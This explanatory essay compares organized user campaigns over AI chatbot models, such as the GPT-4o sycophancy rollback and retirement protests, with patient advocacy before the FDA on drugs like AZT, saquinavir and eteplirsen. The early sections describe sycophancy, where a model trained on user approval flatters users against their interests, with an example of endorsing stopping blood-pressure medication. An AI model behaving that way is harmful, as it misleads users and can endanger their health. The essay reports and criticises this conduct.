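# How organized user campaigns push AI companies toward or away from safer model behavior

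## User campaigns, AI companies and the comparison with drug regulation

A user campaign is coordinated public action by users of a product, or by other people it affects, to change a company's decision about that product. Campaigns about AI chatbots usually concern whether a company should keep a particular model available, how warmly the model should talk, or which requests it should refuse. Two episodes at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, show why such pressure is hard to judge. In April 2025, users complained that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered them too much, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users protested, and the company restored the old model to paying customers within days, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025).

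OpenAI gave in both times, but the changes went in opposite directions. The April complaints pushed it toward a more candid product. The August protest brought back a model that, as Fortune (2026) noted, had been criticized in at least one version for being so agreeable that it was almost sycophantic. A company that always yields to organized users will sometimes correct a mistake and sometimes give up a safer design, and the loudness of the protest is a poor guide to which is happening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States, has faced a similar problem for decades because patient groups campaign for the drugs they want. Some of those campaigns improved its decisions, while others mainly served the drug's maker.

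### Model personality and sycophancy

Most of the campaigns concern a model's personality, meaning the consistent way it talks and responds, including its warmth, agreeableness and readiness to contradict users. Companies use the word to cover more than tone. OpenAI's recruitment notice *Agent Post-Training, Personality* defines it as "much more than writing style or general likability" and includes whether a model handles disagreement honestly. A demand for a "warmer" model may therefore be a request for gentler wording, which need not make the model less truthful, or for a model that contradicts users less often.

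Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. For example, if a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he feels fine, and asks whether that was sensible, a sycophantic model praises him for listening to his body. An honest model can be just as kind while telling him that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling fine is no evidence that he can do without the tablets, and that he should call his doctor today.

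Training on user approval can produce the bad answer without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the relevant stage of training, reinforcement learning, roughly as follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. One possible signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users click. Suppose users approve of 60 percent of answers that agree with them and 55 percent of equally accurate answers that do not. Training on those clicks will push the model toward agreement unless another signal counteracts it. OpenAI thought that something like this happened in April 2025, when the update added a reward based on thumbs data that, in combination with other changes, weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. Users also click before they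 see the consequences of an answer. The man with the tablets gives his thumbs-up within seconds, and any stroke comes later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Who decides, and what reaches them

Responsibility for a model's behavior is spread across a company. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Any employee can propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The document describes intended behavior, and researchers have to train models toward it. The team most concerned with personality had about 14 members when OpenAI moved it into a larger training group in August 2025, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team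 behind ChatGPT's personality*.

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automated tests, has employees try the model by hand, checks safety, and then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The results can conflict. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that the team in charge of tone thought the April update felt off, while users in the A/B test preferred it and returned more often. OpenAI released the update, which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing.

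Retirement is a separate decision to remove a model from a product or from the API, the interface through which outside developers use it. Retention means keeping the model, or its personality, available after a newer one exists. The main argument against retention is expense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It still kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it, partly because many of them were fond of it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A company can also change what users get without changing which models it offers, through safety routing, which automatically passes a sensitive conversation to a different model from the one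 the user chose.

Users can reach the people who make these decisions by several routes, though not every route is open to everyone. Companies receive ratings and usage data automatically. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness, although a flattering model could also raise return rates. Cancellations reduce revenue. Petitions and hashtags make demands public, but they can fail. OpenAI shut down GPT-4o for good in 2026 despite a campaign to keep it that had gathered more than 20,000 signatures, by The Decoder's count. Private messages sometimes alert a company to a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, received a run of strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and he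 asked colleagues to look into it.

The relatives of someone harmed by a chatbot may have no subscription to cancel or replies to rate, but they can go to the press, sue, or complain to regulators, who can demand documents or bring their own cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his life, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company afterwards acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

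Campaigns and ratings carry different information. A rating is a private reaction to one reply from someone who doesn't know how others have rated theirs, whereas a campaign is a public demand about a whole model from people who chose to join, have compared notes, and give reasons. The two can also conflict. The April update pleased users in the A/B test but drew ridicule as soon as everyone had it, probably because people could now see one another's absurd examples. That outcry was largely spontaneous, so it is a borderline case of a campaign, while the August protest, with its hashtag and petitions, is a clear one. Neither ratings nor campaigns provide a statistically representative sample of users, though surveys come closer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), for example, asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how models should behave. But in a survey like this the company picks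 the questions, and nobody has to care much about the answers.

### Why some users organize and others do not

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways dissatisfied customers can respond. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is simple and hurts the seller, but the seller can't tell from a cancelled subscription why the customer left. Voice takes more effort but lets customers explain why they are dissatisfied. The two also work together, since a seller listens more closely to complaints from customers who might leave.

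*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) applied this distinction to the August protest, using 1,482 posts on X. Research on earlier platform protests had found that people turn to collective voice when they would lose a lot by leaving and ordinary ways of complaining work poorly. Lai argues that this was true to an extreme degree for GPT-4o's devotees. Many regarded their companion as inseparable from that particular model, so they could not save it by moving to a competitor and could only protest. Few of the posts describe moving elsewhere, which fits this argument. The cancellations reported at the time fit it less well, and posts collected from a campaign's hashtag would overrepresent users who stayed to argue.

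Hirschman's scheme also assumes that customers notice when a product gets worse. That assumption can fail when a model is sycophantic, because a person harmed by flattery may enjoy every conversation and therefore neither leave nor complain.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson, another economist, gave the standard explanation for why some groups speak up when others with as much to lose stay quiet. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member is tempted to leave the work to others. A person has reason to act only if the difference their own effort makes is worth more to them than the time and trouble it takes. When a few people each have a great deal at stake, some may have reason to act. When the stakes are spread thinly over millions, almost nobody does, even if the total is larger. Suppose that 100,000 users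 would each pay $200 to keep an old model, while 100 million would each be 50 cents better off if the company spent the money on the new one. The majority has more at stake in total, $50 million against $20 million, but 50 cents is too little for any of them to spend an evening campaigning.

These proportions are plausible. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that it had restored the model the previous summer after feedback from "a subset" of paid subscribers. Fortune estimated that 0.1 percent was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That base may be too low, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite 800 million weekly users. The share also dates from January 2026, when most people had moved to newer models, so it is weak evidence of how many cared in August 2025. Those who did care had a lot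 at stake. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some who had lost a way of working and others who felt bereaved.

Olson's theory does not easily explain why these users campaigned. A hundred thousand people is not a small group in Olson's sense, and one more signature on a petition of 20,000 changes almost nothing, so someone who considered only the effect of their signature would not sign. But a post takes a minute, and protesting alongside people who share one's grief is rewarding in itself. The theory still gives a reason not to conclude that nobody would be better off with the less flattering model just because nobody campaigns for it.

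### How the FDA approves a drug

Patient campaigns try to influence a procedure with fixed stages. The FDA describes these stages in its guide for consumers and covers the review itself in *Step 4*.

1. The company tests the drug on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for testing it on people.
2. The company runs human trials in three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people, phase 2 a few dozen to about 300, and phase 3 several hundred to about 3,000.
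3. The company applies for approval and hands over all its data. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Its staff then take 6 to 10 months: doctors and statisticians examine the clinical results, pharmacologists examine the animal studies, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data.
4. If the case raises hard questions, the FDA may convene an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts and lay representatives. The committee hears comments from the public, discusses the evidence and usually votes. The FDA generally follows its advice but does not have to.
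5. The review team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. The FDA either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong, after which the company can supply more evidence, ask for a hearing or give up.
6. The FDA keeps watching for side effects that the trials were too small or too short to reveal.

"Safe", in this procedure, means that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks.

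The FDA has a shorter route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious illnesses with no satisfactory treatment. It accepts an indirect measure that it thinks will probably predict benefit, such as a fall in the amount of HIV in the blood, in place of proof that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they fail.

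The advisory committee's public hearing is patients' most visible chance to be heard. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process*, based on interviews with 30 current and former committee members, lists less visible ones, such as informal listening sessions with FDA staff and meetings on particular diseases. It says the FDA began formally engaging with patients in 1988 and that the first patient representative joined a committee within five years. Some committees still have no patient representative, and some representatives cannot vote.

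### Two kinds of error, and capture

An official deciding whether to approve a drug can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through a harmful or useless drug, and a false rejection keeps out a good one. A stricter standard of evidence reduces false approvals but causes more false rejections, or at least longer delays. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Reporters can find people injured by a bad drug, but patients who died without a good one usually never learned that it would have helped. Patient groups make those deaths visible, which raises the waiting cost, the political or commercial harm to a decision-maker from each further period of delay. This pressure helps when the drug works, but patients often can't know whether it does.

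With chatbots, unlike drugs, the harm from withdrawing a product may be easier to see than the harm from keeping it available. Users protested within hours when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, while the harm that flattery did to some users became known only after months of reporting and several lawsuits.

Capture occurs when a body meant to serve the public, or a group meant to speak for users, comes to serve the seller. This can happen without bribery, since a patient charity that depends on a drugmaker's donations may come to see things as the drugmaker does. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees* (Millman, 2026) summarizes a study in which Genevieve Kanter and Toni Mankowitz of the University of Southern California examined nearly 240 voting meetings of 12 FDA committees between 2013 and 2022. In nearly 40 percent of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative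 had active ties to an advocacy group that drugmakers funded. In 11 percent, the money came from the company whose product was under review. Such ties often went undisclosed. The figures don't show whether these ties changed any votes.

Patient groups are a useful comparison for AI users because both know first-hand what a product does for them and have a great deal at stake, but have limited means of judging whether it works or harms them over time, and sometimes share an interest with the seller. Patient groups also have a much longer record, and we can use votes, trial results and later withdrawals to check whether a campaign was right. The comparison is weakest on who makes the decision. The FDA relies on the drug company's data, but it does not make the drug or profit from selling it. An AI company builds and tests the model and rules on complaints about it, and when it brings a model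 back in response to a campaign, it also keeps the subscriptions of the people who asked.

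## Patient campaigns that improved drug decisions

### Risk information for the contraceptive pill, 1970

In the 1960s, American doctors received warnings about the contraceptive pill, but the women who took it usually did not. British researchers had linked the pill to dangerous blood clots by 1968. In 1969 the journalist Barbara Seaman collected the evidence in *The Doctors' Case Against the Pill*. Her book helped persuade Senator Gaylord Nelson to hold hearings, which opened in January 1970. Nelson called doctors and scientists as witnesses, nearly all of them men. Alice Wolfson and other members of D.C. Women's Liberation interrupted from the audience to ask why no women who had taken the pill were testifying, and why nobody had told them about the risks.

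In March the FDA's commissioner, Charles Edwards, told the senators that the agency would require a leaflet for patients in every packet. The draft ran to about 600 words. After medical organizations complained that it would come between doctors and their patients, and manufacturers objected, the FDA cut it to about 100 words. The short version still named blood clots as the most serious known side effect. In 1978 the FDA required a much fuller leaflet.

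The leaflet was an improvement because it told women about a real danger without keeping the drug from anyone. In a Newsweek poll taken around the time of the hearings, about two-thirds of pill users said no doctor had told them of the hazards. The publicity also had a downside. Nearly a fifth of users in the same poll said they had stopped taking the pill, and some of them probably became pregnant. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than the pill does. It is harder to say how much the protesters achieved, since Seaman and Nelson had already brought the issue to public attention.

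### AIDS activists and access to drugs, 1987 to 1992

AIDS activists had the opposite complaint, that the FDA was protecting dying people from risks they were willing to take. In 1988 the only approved drug against HIV was AZT, which many patients could not tolerate. On October 11 of that year, more than a thousand supporters of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, converged on the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. (The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the crowd at about 1,500.) As the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996), they made these demands:

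- The FDA should release drugs once phase 1 trials had shown them to be safe, if there was a theoretical reason to think they worked.
- Researchers should stop running double-blind placebo trials, in which some patients unknowingly take a dummy pill.
- Trials should not forbid participants to take medicines that prevent the infections AIDS patients often die of.
- Women, people of color, drug users and other affected groups should be able to join trials.
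- Medicaid and private insurers should pay for experimental drugs.

ACT UP said it was asking only for quicker decisions, not for drugs without safety or efficacy, according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). But its first demand, to release drugs after Phase 1 trials, went further. Those trials are too small to show whether a drug works, so doctors would have been prescribing drugs with only theoretical reasons to think they worked.

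An interim rule for speeding up treatments for life-threatening illnesses took effect ten days after the protest. FDA (1988) reasoned that patients with such illnesses generally accept greater risks. Federal regulations take longer than ten days to write, so the protest can't have produced this one, although the earlier months of pressure may have helped. The rule still required companies to repeat their phase 2 results in a second study, barring extraordinary circumstances, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Requires Replication of Phase II Findings* (1988).

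The activists taught themselves how drug trials work. Mark Harrington, who was writing film scripts when he found ACT UP, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for members. Iris Long, who had spent 20 years as a pharmaceutical chemist, taught new recruits. Brenda Lein in San Francisco took home a foot-high stack of papers on one drug and read it about ten times before it made sense. People typically started with the plan of a single trial, then learned the relevant biology and regulations. Epstein writes that once activists could discuss these subjects fluently, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to answer them on the merits.

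This knowledge helped campaigners make a better argument than their slogans had. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, objected that if patients could easily get an experimental drug, trials of it would slow or stop. Martin Delaney, head of the San Francisco group Project Inform, replied in 1988 that restricting access was already ruining the trials. Patients lied or paid bribes to get in, secretly took other drugs, pooled their pills so that nobody got only placebo, and dropped out if they found out they were taking the placebo. He argued that if desperate people had another way to get the drug, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

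Jim Eigo and other New York activists turned this idea into a scheme called the parallel track. ACT UP/New York's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) devoted a section to it. Once a drug had passed phase 1, people who could not join the next trial, perhaps because they lived too far away or did not meet its entry criteria, would get the drug free while the trial continued. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, had once shared Cooper's worry, but he endorsed the scheme in June 1989.

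Patients began receiving the drug ddI this way that September. David Kessler, who became FDA commissioner the following year, said in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994) that 26,000 patients received it and that the manufacturer gathered safety data on nearly 8,000 people outside the formal trials. *Ten Texts on Saquinavir* (Harrington, 2001) gives a lower figure of 16,000 patients. Researchers still finished the main ddI trial, so Cooper's fear did not come true in this case, though Kessler acknowledged that wide access could make recruiting for trials harder.

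Activists also wanted a say in which trials took place. In November 1989, they attended their first meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government-funded network that ran many of the trials. A thousand people demonstrated at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990. After months of pressure, the network gave activists and people with HIV votes on every committee, according to Treatment Action Group's *The Crisis in Clinical AIDS Research*.

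A patient representative on an FDA committee did not necessarily vote according to his own judgment. In April 1992, Harrington represented patients on the committee reviewing ddC, a drug made by Hoffmann-La Roche. He saw no evidence that it was safe and effective, but he voted to approve it for use alongside AZT. He thought his role was to represent the community, and most of the activists he had consulted wanted it approved.

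### From ddI to accelerated approval

The application for ddI, in April 1991, rested on early studies of 170 adults and 98 children. A trial that would provide better evidence was still comparing patients who stayed on AZT after taking it for a long time with patients who switched to ddI. The FDA took the unusual step of looking at the trial's results before it finished. They showed that ddI slightly raised patients' CD4 counts, the number of a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. The advisory committee voted five to two in favor, and the FDA approved ddI in October 1991 on the condition that the company submit the final results. Six months later, those results showed that patients benefited and allowed the FDA to recommend a lower, safer dose.

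San Francisco activists wanted to make this a general policy, which they called conditional approval. Unlike the parallel track, it would let companies earn money from early access, though they would have to pay for the follow-up studies. Vice President Quayle's council on deregulation liked the idea. Some New York activists feared that companies would take the early sales and never produce the data.

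The FDA's final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), made the activists' idea official that December under the name accelerated approval. The FDA expected follow-up studies to be under way when it approved a drug, and it could withdraw the drug if the company did not pursue them diligently. Paul Leber, an FDA division director, had objected that trusting unproven indirect measures meant trusting the "speculations of experts", according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent with FD&C Act*. He had a point, because some heart drugs had suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict death after a heart attack, and yet raised the death rate. The FDA acknowledged that example but answered that experts would judge each measure case by case and that companies would have to settle the remaining doubt.

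This bargain worked for ddI. Patients got the drug about six months before it was proven effective. But the trial was already well advanced when the FDA acted, and the policy depended on companies being willing to finish their studies, a weakness that later companies exploited.

### The Concorde trial and the case against early treatment

In April 1993, the first results of Concorde, a British and French trial of AZT in people with HIV but no symptoms, cast doubt on the value of CD4 counts. American researchers had stopped a similar trial in 1989, after an average of 55 weeks, because 33 of about 500 people on placebo had developed AIDS, compared with 11 of about 500 on the lower of two doses of AZT. The FDA then extended AZT's approval to people without symptoms whose CD4 counts were below 500 per cubic millimeter of blood, an estimated 600,000 Americans.

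The Concorde trial followed patients for longer. It gave AZT immediately to 877 people and a placebo to 872 others until they developed symptoms. After three years, 92 percent of the people treated early and 93 percent of those treated late were alive. The two groups had progressed to illness at about the same rate, even though the early group had higher CD4 counts.

This is good evidence that not every expansion of access is a success. Based on a short trial, the FDA had encouraged many fairly healthy people to take a toxic drug, and the drug's first-year advantage seems to have faded. It is weaker evidence against the activists, because the early-treatment decision followed a conventional placebo trial and a unanimous committee vote, and some activists had long attacked AZT as a poison. Concorde compared early with late treatment, so it did not show that AZT was useless to people already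 ill.

Defenders of early treatment also pointed out that the Concorde investigators had let patients whose CD4 counts fell below 500 switch to AZT before they had symptoms, and 282 of the 872 people in the late group did so. The statisticians still counted them as late starters, which is standard practice but makes the groups look more alike. The trial's dose was also twice what had become usual.

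The switching could have hidden a modest benefit from early treatment, but it is less likely to have hidden a large one. Even if all 282 had switched on the first day, about two-thirds of the late group would have remained untreated, and a large benefit should have shown up in a comparison with them. The switching could still have hidden a large benefit if the people who switched were the ones with the most to gain, which is possible because their counts were falling.

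John James, who edited *AIDS Treatment News*, argued that researchers should check whether the individual patients whose CD4 counts rose did better, instead of comparing averages. But those patients might have done better without the drug. CD4 counts had correctly predicted a benefit from ddI but wrongly predicted one from early AZT treatment, so a rise in the count was a reason to hope that a drug worked and to keep testing it.

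### Saquinavir and the split among activists, 1994 to 1995

By 1994, some of the people who had won faster approval thought companies were abusing it. Roche had promised follow-up studies when the FDA approved ddC in 1992 and had not delivered them. A government-funded trial had found that adding ddC to AZT had no overall benefit in patients who had already been taking AZT.

Roche's next HIV drug was saquinavir, an early member of a new class called protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme the virus needs to mature. The main evidence came from a 24-week trial with 302 patients. Those who took saquinavir with both AZT and ddC had the best laboratory results, but saquinavir with AZT looked only about as good as ddC with AZT, which was weak support for the drug. The trial was too small to show whether saquinavir kept patients healthy or helped them live longer. Roche still prepared to ask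 for accelerated approval.

On June 16, 1994, eight activists wrote to Kessler asking him not to invite the application yet. Four, including Harrington, belonged to the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which former ACT UP members had founded in New York, and the others came from three allied organizations. They said too few people had taken saquinavir for long enough to establish its safety, and that Roche's planned follow-up trials were too weak. They also worried that once the FDA had approved saquinavir, researchers would feel ethically obliged to test new protease inhibitors against it instead of against a placebo. If nobody knew whether saquinavir worked, a trial showing that a new drug was equally good would not establish that either drug worked.

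TAG proposed a very large but simple trial. By September it had in mind 18,000 people taking part for two to five years, according to Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. All would receive standard care, with half also getting a protease inhibitor and the other half a placebo. ACT UP had demanded an end to placebo trials six years earlier. "We were naive," TAG's Spencer Cox told the magazine.

Other activists were furious. Delaney wanted protease inhibitors approved as fast as possible, even if nobody would know how well they worked, and he circulated a statement defending accelerated approval, according to POZ's *TAG ACT UP in Hot Fax War*. Jeff Getty of ACT UP/Golden Gate said he had expected to have a protease inhibitor in his medicine cabinet by November. An anonymous circular called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". Some people who had fought drug companies for years were now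 on the same side as Roche, which Harrington says had helped stir up the anger by faxing TAG's letter to scores of activist groups.

Each camp had a serious argument. A trial that reports in three years doesn't help a patient with months to live. But a patient offered a drug of unknown value may lose time by refusing it or suffer side effects for no benefit by taking it. TAG added that the activists who wanted speed tended to have good doctors and early access to experimental treatments, while most people with HIV had neither. This was a fair criticism of how well the activists represented patients, though it applied to TAG as well. Harrington later admitted that the group should have consulted more widely before writing to Kessler.

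Kessler heard from both sides. In November 1994 he said that the FDA had to provide both "access and answers", and he kept accelerated approval. The FDA did not approve saquinavir that year. Roche redesigned its trials, partly in response to TAG and others. Harrington later claimed that the company doubled the size of its trials, which is roughly right for only one of them. TAG's own papers from 1994 and 1995 show that this trial grew from a planned 1,800 patients to 3,300, while the other shrank from 1,200 to 900.

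A year later TAG reversed its position. Harrington (1995) judged in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* that Roche had substantially met the group's conditions, because large trials were running and the company had at last opened an early-access program. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 for use in combination with older drugs.

It is uncertain whether the delay helped patients. Harrington argues that it did, because only about 4 percent of each dose of saquinavir reached the bloodstream, and a weak dose lets HIV develop resistance that can carry over to other drugs in the class. Two much stronger drugs in that class, ritonavir and indinavir, arrived in early 1996, and he argues that an earlier launch of saquinavir would have left thousands of people unable to benefit from them. A later trial gives this some support. Patients who had taken saquinavir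 for about two years responded less well to indinavir than patients in other trials of such drugs. But the trial had only 72 patients, and many had also taken older drugs one at a time, which also encourages resistance.

On the other side, Roche reported in May 1996 that saquinavir combined with an older drug had prolonged the lives of people with advanced disease. Some people who died in 1995 might therefore have lived long enough on it to get the better drugs. Nobody has counted the people in either group. TAG's caution also had limits. In 1995 TAG backed approval at a dose it already suspected was too low, and two years later Harrington denounced Roche for that dose.

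The better evidence for TAG's position comes from ritonavir. Harrington says that its maker, Abbott, ran a TAG-designed trial in which patients took ritonavir or a placebo on top of whichever older drugs they chose. Within six months, ritonavir had halved the risk of death in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA gave it full approval almost at once. Requiring proof that such a strong drug saves lives need not delay it much. Weak drugs take longer to test, but patients lose the least by waiting for them.

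### What the successful campaigns had in common

These campaigners understood the evidence well enough to argue about it. Seaman had read the medical literature on the pill, and ACT UP's members could point to flaws that a trial's designers had missed. Many also bore the risks themselves. Harrington had HIV, and so did many of those on the other side, who wanted saquinavir sooner. But personal risk did not make them representative. Kessler noted that 85 percent of the people who received another HIV drug, d4T, before its approval were white.

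Project Inform and TAG were independent of drug companies, but not completely. Project Inform accepted $150,000 from AZT's maker, Burroughs Wellcome, in 1992, and TAG took small donations from the same company, according to Epstein. The two groups then took opposite sides over saquinavir, so the donations do not explain the split.

All three campaigns asked for better information at some point, but not all of their demands were wise. If the FDA had given ACT UP everything it asked for in 1988, there would have been no placebo trials, and the ritonavir result might have taken longer or never come. The campaigns succeeded partly because officials accepted the case for wider access but refused to give up controlled trials. An AI company can respond to a user campaign in the same way, for instance by keeping an old model available but refusing to weaken its safeguards.

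The activists also don't deserve all the credit. They were pushing in the same direction as a Republican administration that wanted less regulation, and underground buyers' clubs were already importing unapproved drugs. Kessler later suggested that the FDA would have approved the new drugs in due time anyway. Peter Staley, a veteran of ACT UP and TAG, disputed this, telling POZ that Kessler had left out the activists' role and the parallel track, which ACT UP designed. Staley's point about the parallel track is well supported, because the idea can be traced from activists' proposals to Fauci's announcement. It is much harder to determine who deserves credit for the timing of particular approvals.

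Because these cases were chosen for turning out well, they don't show that an official can trust a campaign just because its members are knowledgeable, sincere and personally at risk. Campaigners with all three traits can still be wrong about a drug. Broader research offers limited help. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, found only 15 studies since 1990 that tested such factors, and ten of them mainly measured how quickly the FDA approved drugs, not whether it was right to approve them.

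## Patient campaigns that helped weak or risky drugs onto the market

### Eteplirsen and the 52 speakers, 2016

The parents who campaigned for eteplirsen knew the science well, and their sons' lives were at stake. They helped win the drug's approval, but ten years later no placebo-controlled trial has shown that it slows the disease it was approved to treat.

Their sons had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease in which the body cannot make dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Boys with Duchenne usually stop walking by their early teens, and many still died by their mid-20s, as Fortune (2016) noted. The FDA had never approved a drug for it. Sarepta Therapeutics' drug eteplirsen makes cells skip part of the faulty gene's instructions so they can make a shorter, partly working dystrophin. It suits about 13 percent of patients.

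Sarepta's main evidence came from 12 boys. For 24 weeks, eight took eteplirsen and four took a placebo, and the two groups did not clearly differ in how far they could walk. All 12 then took the drug, and Sarepta compared them with 13 untreated boys from earlier records, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel doubts Sarepta has shown eteplirsen's efficacy* (2016). After four years, the treated boys could walk about 160 meters farther in six minutes than the untreated boys. The difference is large, but the evidence is weak because walking distance depends partly on effort, and the treated boys knew they were getting the drug. They may also have had better care than the boys in the records.

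Duchenne UK's *FDA AdComm for Eteplirsen* counted more than 900 patients, relatives and carers at the advisory committee's meeting on April 25, 2016. Fifty-two people spoke in the public hearing, nearly all in favor of approval. The loud applause seemed to rattle some of the FDA staff presenting doubts about the data, according to RAPS (2016), a society for regulatory specialists. The committee still voted seven to three, with three abstentions, that the trial did not show that eteplirsen worked. A finding that the drug raised dystrophin enough to predict a benefit would have justified accelerated approval, but the members voted seven to six against it, as Xconomy's *Near-Term FDA Nod Unlikely For Duchenne Drug After Negative Vote* reported.

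The three members who abstained said the parents' testimony had moved them, according to Duchenne UK, a charity that supported the drug. Another member, Chiadi Onyike of Johns Hopkins University, found some of the families' accounts meaningful but noted that the trial had not measured the changes they described. If a mother says her son can still lift a cup, researchers can count how many treated and untreated boys of his age can do so. Her story cannot replace that count, because families whose sons got worse on the drug had less reason to travel to Maryland to testify.

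According to MDedge's *Do Neurology Patient Advocacy Groups Wield Too Much Power?*, Sarepta funds patient groups, most of the speakers came from such groups, and the company mobilized families to press the FDA after the vote. These ties don't show that anyone was insincere. A father who believes that eteplirsen is keeping his son on his feet will say so without a grant, but a company has no reason to organize families who think its drug has failed.

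The parents had a serious case for eteplirsen. Their sons were losing muscle that no later drug could restore, they had nothing else to take, and the drug seemed to have few side effects, so a parent could reasonably choose to try it. More than 35 academic experts also complained that the FDA's briefing documents contained errors (Brennan, 2016, *Academic DMD Experts Criticize ‘Errors’ in FDA Ad Com Briefing Documents*). But approval allowed Sarepta to charge about $300,000 a year for a typical patient, and it made a placebo trial harder to run. An early-access program like the one for ddI could have supplied the drug while a better trial went on.

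Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug center, granted eteplirsen accelerated approval that September over her reviewers' objections. She thought the rise in dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. In 12 boys with usable muscle samples, average dystrophin had risen only from 0.16 percent of the healthy level to 0.44 percent after 48 weeks. Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, appealed her decision and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". He told Woodcock that this could be the first time a center director had overruled both a review team and an advisory committee on whether a drug worked, according to RAPS. The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand.

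It is unclear how far the campaign swayed her. FDA staff briefed her eight times before Sarepta applied for approval and seven times afterwards, according to Pink Sheet's *The Greatest FDA Advisory Committees Of All Time Part IV*, so she had followed the drug closely long before the hearing. Forrest and colleagues note that she had also raised the concern that rejection could threaten Sarepta's finances.

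### What the confirming trials found

The FDA told Sarepta to run another trial of eteplirsen and expected it to finish in 2020. The trial finished on September 7, 2026, according to the registry entry in DataLookout's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen*. It compared high doses with the approved dose and had no placebo group, so equal results would not show that any dose works.

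Better evidence comes from two sister drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, which act in the same way on other parts of the gene. The FDA gave them accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021, again because they raised dystrophin. In the confirmatory trial, ESSENCE, 228 boys took one of the drugs or a placebo for 96 weeks. The main measure was how fast they could climb four steps. The treated boys did better by only 0.06 steps per second, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.309), according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026). Walking tests showed no significant benefit either, although dystrophin had gone up. ESSENCE did not test eteplirsen and cannot rule out a small or slow benefit, but it does undermine the assumption behind all three approvals, that a slight rise in dystrophin will probably help a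 boy move.

Sarepta (2025) said that the pandemic had affected the trial and that a meaningful effect appeared once it left out the affected data. Missed doses could hide a benefit. But the company's later analysis dropped about 23 boys, a tenth of the total, and researchers who already know that a trial has failed can often find a subset of the data that looks better. The FDA aims to decide by February 28, 2027 whether to convert the two accelerated approvals into ordinary ones. Pat Furlong, who founded the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, welcomed the review and thanked the agency for its adaptability.

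The ESSENCE trial took nine years, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. Sarepta had little financial reason to hurry, since its three drugs of this type brought in $965.6 million in 2025 alone (Sarepta, 2026). Some New York AIDS activists had feared that accelerated approval would lead to this kind of delay.

### Aducanumab, 2021

Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on about 3,300 people in two trials. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After adding later data, Biogen reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit. About a third of high-dose patients had brain swelling, which usually caused no symptoms but was occasionally dangerous.

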